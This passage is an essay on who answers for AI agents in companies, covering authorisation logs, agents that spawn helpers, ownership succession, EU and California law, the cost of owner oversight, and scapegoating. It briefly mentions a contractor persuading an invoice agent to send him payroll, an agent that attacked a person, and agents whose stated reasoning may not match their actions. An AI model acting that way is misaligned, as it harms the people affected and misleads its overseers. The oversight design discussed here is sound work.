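An owner also needs to find out who asked the agent to do what. The owner of an invoice agent should not have to answer for a contractor who persuaded it to send him the payroll. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user, and Booth and colleagues want to link each action to both the agent and the person whose authority the agent used.

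One IMDA case study describes Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The system records each step, including blocked ones, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

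If the agent overpays someone within the limit, the log shows that the director set the limit, and she can explain why. She does not have to approve each payment, so the company keeps most of its saving. This account comes from the company itself, which sells this kind of technology. Payroll also suits the method unusually well, because the director knows the right total in advance to within a small margin. Such an authorisation would be much harder to write for an agent that negotiates with customers.

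The log should record what the agent did. The agent's own explanation is only a clue, and IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions. A reader who commented on NIST's post pointed out that an agent may switch tools or hand work to another agent halfway through, so that every permission is valid but the actions taken together no longer match what the person originally wanted. A log can't settle this automatically, so somebody has to compare the result with the request.

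### Agents that start other agents

Suppose an invoice agent starts three helpers, and each helper starts three more. There are now 13 agents, but the register lists only one. An owner with ten agents that do this is responsible for 130.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle this badly, because their designers generally assumed that each login belonged to one individual. For now, it advises tying every agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. That is too loose for assigning an accountable owner, because a supervising agent can't be held accountable and a department can only answer through somebody in it. The company should therefore trace each agent to a person.

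Under stricter rules, the owner of the original agent would also own all its helpers. A helper would get no permission its parent agent lacked, and would lose its access when the task ended. The company would also cap the number of helpers and count them when working out how much time the owner needs. NIST describes standards under development, such as Transaction Tokens, that would carry a person's authorisation along the whole chain of agents and narrow it at each step. With such a record, an owner could see, for example, that helper 11 had deleted a file on behalf of a particular accounts clerk.

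The NIST project will at first cover only agents inside an organisation, not those from unknown outsiders, so it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh find out who ran the agent that attacked him.

### When an owner leaves

If nobody names a sponsor for an agent, Entra Agent ID normally assigns the person who created it. This ensures that the agent has a named sponsor, but that person may be a junior developer with no say over how the business uses the agent, and will eventually change jobs.

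When a sponsor leaves, the system passes the agents to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft warns that unless the customer has set up automated workflows, the system doesn't notify the manager that he is now responsible for the agents, which keep running with all their permissions. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, the workflows can email the manager and any co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship. Administrators can also clear a backlog in bulk. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) describes a rule that finds agents whose makers have left and gives them to the makers' managers, but it works only for agents built with one particular Microsoft tool.

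Automatic succession keeps the register complete but can make it misleading. If a manager has eight staff who own ten agents each, and three of them leave in job cuts, he inherits 30 agents at once. The register still shows an owner for every agent. It would be better to transfer ownership only when the new owner accepts it, after seeing what the agent can do, how often it has needed attention and what worried the last owner. The same should apply when someone changes roles, since a person who moves from procurement to marketing may still be listed as the purchasing agent's owner but no longer know what it is doing.

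If nobody accepts the agent within, say, two weeks, the company should turn it off. Turning it off also has to be somebody's job. Simform, a software firm, points out that in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, no role is responsible by default for deleting abandoned agents. Microsoft has been adding policies for inactive agents, according to the change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, but a rule about inactivity would not catch an ownerless agent that is still sending emails, which is more dangerous than an idle one.

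Shutting down an agent suddenly can itself cause harm, for example if the agent pays suppliers or watches for break-ins. So the company might first block the agent's irreversible actions, then disable it, and delete it only if nobody has missed it for a month. IMDA gives similar advice for emergencies. If an agent needs approval and can't reach its human supervisor, the system should refuse the action.

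### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that sorts invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so a company could run hundreds of such agents without the requirement applying. Even where it applies, the overseer need not be the person who answers for the decision to use the system.

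California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. The law doesn't require anyone to decide in advance who will answer for an agent's actions.

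The official models and Microsoft's product cover the four conditions unevenly:

| | Authority to stop the agent | Information | Time | A forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Procedures for taking agents offline, but no one person in charge of them | Logs and alerts | Tracking of how quickly reviewers respond | Regular audits of human oversight |
| Digital Transformation Agency | No explicit power for the owner of an AI use | Monitoring and records | Owners can delegate the work | A senior official in each agency, and a copy of the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months |
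| Microsoft | Sponsors can disable an agent | Permissions and sign-in logs | Left to the customer | Left to the customer |
| EU AI Act | Overseers must have the necessary authority | Training, and logs kept for at least six months | "Necessary support", without a figure | National regulators |

The four cover the owner's time least, though it is the condition that costs the most. None of them sets a maximum number of agents per owner or a minimum number of hours per agent.

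### What it costs to own 1,200 agents

Suppose a firm runs 1,200 agents. Each agent produces 50 exceptions a month, which are cases it can't settle or that set off an alert, and an owner spends five minutes on each exception. Owners would then spend 250 minutes a month on each agent, or 5,000 hours a month on all of them.

With 30 owners, each has 40 agents and needs about 167 hours a month, a full month's work. With 120 owners, each has ten agents and needs about 42 hours, a quarter of a working month. The firm might also appoint 30 owners but let them spend only a quarter of their time on the job.

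Suppose an hour of an owner's time costs $60, and the agents were expected to save $6 million a year after the cost of the software. That estimate did not include the cost of owners' time.

| | 30 owners, full time | 30 owners, quarter time | 120 owners, quarter time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per owner | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Exceptions per owner per month | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Hours per owner per month | 167 | 42 | 42 |
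| Time per exception | 5 min | 1 min 15 s | 5 min |
| Cost of owners' time per year | $3.6 million | $0.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Saving left per year | $2.4 million | $5.1 million | $2.4 million |

With 30 part-time owners, every agent has an owner and every exception gets a response. The firm seems to save an extra $2.7 million, but the entire saving comes from owners spending 75 seconds on cases that need five minutes.

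Replacing 30 full-time owners with 120 part-time ones costs nothing extra in this example, because the total work is the same. The part-time owners can stay in the departments that use the agents, where they are more likely to notice a strange price or an angry customer. If exceptions double in a bad month, a part-time owner can also put off other work to spend 83 hours on them, whereas a full-time owner would need 333 hours and doesn't have them. But part-time owners may neglect their agents whenever their other job gets busy.

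The forum costs money too. If someone questions each of the 120 owners for an hour a month, the two sides together spend 240 hours a month, which costs about $173,000 a year and reduces the saving to about $2.2 million. That is still worth having, but it is little more than a third of the $6 million in the business case, and it would disappear if each agent produced 81 exceptions a month instead of 50. A firm that has already cut staff because it expected to save $6 million will find it hard to pay for the owners.

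### Reducing the number of exceptions

Cutting one exception per agent per month saves $72,000 a year across the 1,200 agents. A manager can do this by fixing whatever causes the exceptions or by raising the alert threshold so that owners hear about fewer problems, and the saving looks the same in the budget either way.

Sorting tasks by risk before launch is a more honest way to save owners' time. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, did this when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and a qualified engineer has to approve it. The agent does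 not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences. That figure doesn't include the time engineers spend on approvals, so the net saving may be smaller. Its scoring also looks too generous in treating requests for access as fully reversible. A company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it can't make somebody forget the documents they have read.

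A firm then has to check whether its owners use their five minutes. IMDA suggests measuring how fast reviewers respond and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, or that the agent is very good. The firm can test this by adding a few deliberately wrong cases to the queue. If owners catch nine out of ten, that suggests the rate is low because the agent makes few mistakes.

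### Making only the company liable

Some would hold the company, rather than any individual, strictly liable for whatever its agents do. The company chose how much to spend on checks, has the money to compensate people, and knows better than any regulator how to organise its own staff. Strict liability would also remove any temptation to scapegoat an employee. AB 316 fits this approach because it rules out one of the easier defences.

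Company liability is a weak incentive when harms are small, because most people who suffer a small harm never claim compensation. In the example, the firm saves $2.7 million a year by rushing its exceptions. If it pays compensation for only a tenth of the resulting harm, rushing stays profitable until the harm exceeds $27 million a year. Higher damages could correct for this in theory, but only if courts knew how much harm went unreported. A firm can also pay without finding out what went wrong, as Nissenbaum observed of liability in general. Company liability works better as a reason for the firm to give its agents' owners enough time than as a substitute for those owners.

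### Splitting ownership

Dividing ownership between the people who built an agent and the department that uses it can seem sensible, because each knows things that the other doesn't. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that Australian agencies consider sharing accountability with their technology staff. It makes its own system owner and executive sponsor jointly responsible for implementing AI safely. Microsoft allows an agent up to 100 sponsors, of which up to five can be groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights.

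Several people should be able to stop an agent, since one of them may be on holiday, and they can share the work of looking after it. But only one person should answer for it, because making several people answerable risks diffusion of responsibility. That is why one safety lead did better than shared responsibility in the experiment with teams of AI agents. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, comes close to this arrangement with a system that drafts internal reports. One team builds and monitors the system, another advises on risk, and specialists check the drafts, but a single "use case owner" remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.

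Builders still have to answer for their own mistakes. If the IT department gives an agent access that its owner never asked for, the owner should be able to point to the register and refer the forum to IT. Referring the forum to an outside supplier is harder. IMDA advises companies to settle obligations in the contract, ask suppliers for logs and separate agent identities, and limit or avoid using the agent if the supplier can't provide them.

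### Legal status for agents without an owner

Neither company liability nor a register helps when nobody can find the company or person behind an agent. One suggestion is to give such an agent limited legal status, so that a court can act against the agent itself. Maritime law has long done something similar with ships. A creditor who can't reach a shipowner abroad can have the ship seized and sold without having to prove who was to blame.

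This works for ships because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An agent may own nothing, and its operator can copy it to another server within minutes. Lawmakers could require every agent to have a deposit or insurance before it may trade, but somebody would have to pay for it, and the insurer would want to identify that person. Legal status could also make things worse by giving companies a reason to disown their agents. A firm could set up an agent with a small deposit, take the profits and leave victims to sue the agent, which would create an accountability sink with the law's approval.

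It seems more promising to require the companies that host agents or process their payments to know who operates them, and to cut off agents whose operators they can't identify. This would not catch someone running an agent on a home computer, but a court order against the agent would achieve little there either. Agents inside a company don't need legal status, because the company can turn off any agent that has no owner.

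### Whether the owner becomes the next scapegoat

A named owner is easy to blame. A company might appoint 120 owners, give them no time for the role, and after the first disaster dismiss the one listed in the register. That owner would then be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Employees have good reason to be suspicious, particularly if they are appointed in the same week as the job cuts.

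Part of the answer is to let people refuse to own an agent. Before accepting one, an owner should see its permissions and expected workload, and be able to say in writing what is missing. Suppose an owner with 40 agents asks for 167 hours a month and the finance director grants 42. If the company keeps both the request and the reply, and an agent then does harm through an exception the owner had only 75 seconds to review, the finance director has to explain why he or she granted so little time. The owner answers only for how she used the 42 hours, for instance whether she looked at the riskiest cases first. Britain's rule for senior managers in finance, which is based on whether they took reasonable steps, suggests a similar test.

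Before discussing fault, the forum should therefore establish whether the owner could have stopped the agent that day, what she could have seen in the logs and how long she had to look at them. The people who ask should not work for the manager whose budget benefits from the agent, and the owner's bonus should not depend on keeping it running.

This protects some people better than others. A junior employee on a temporary contract can't realistically refuse an agent, even if the policy allows it, so owners need to be senior enough to refuse and to be taken seriously when they ask for more time. Owners may also start collecting paperwork to defend themselves, as TSB's managers did with their suppliers' assurances. A forum can discourage this by giving no credit for documents that nobody acted on, and by asking when the owner last stopped an agent and what happened next.

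Even a careful internal record won't stop a newspaper from naming the person closest to the agent. But without a named owner, that person might be the last employee to click "approve", who would have no written record of having asked for more time.
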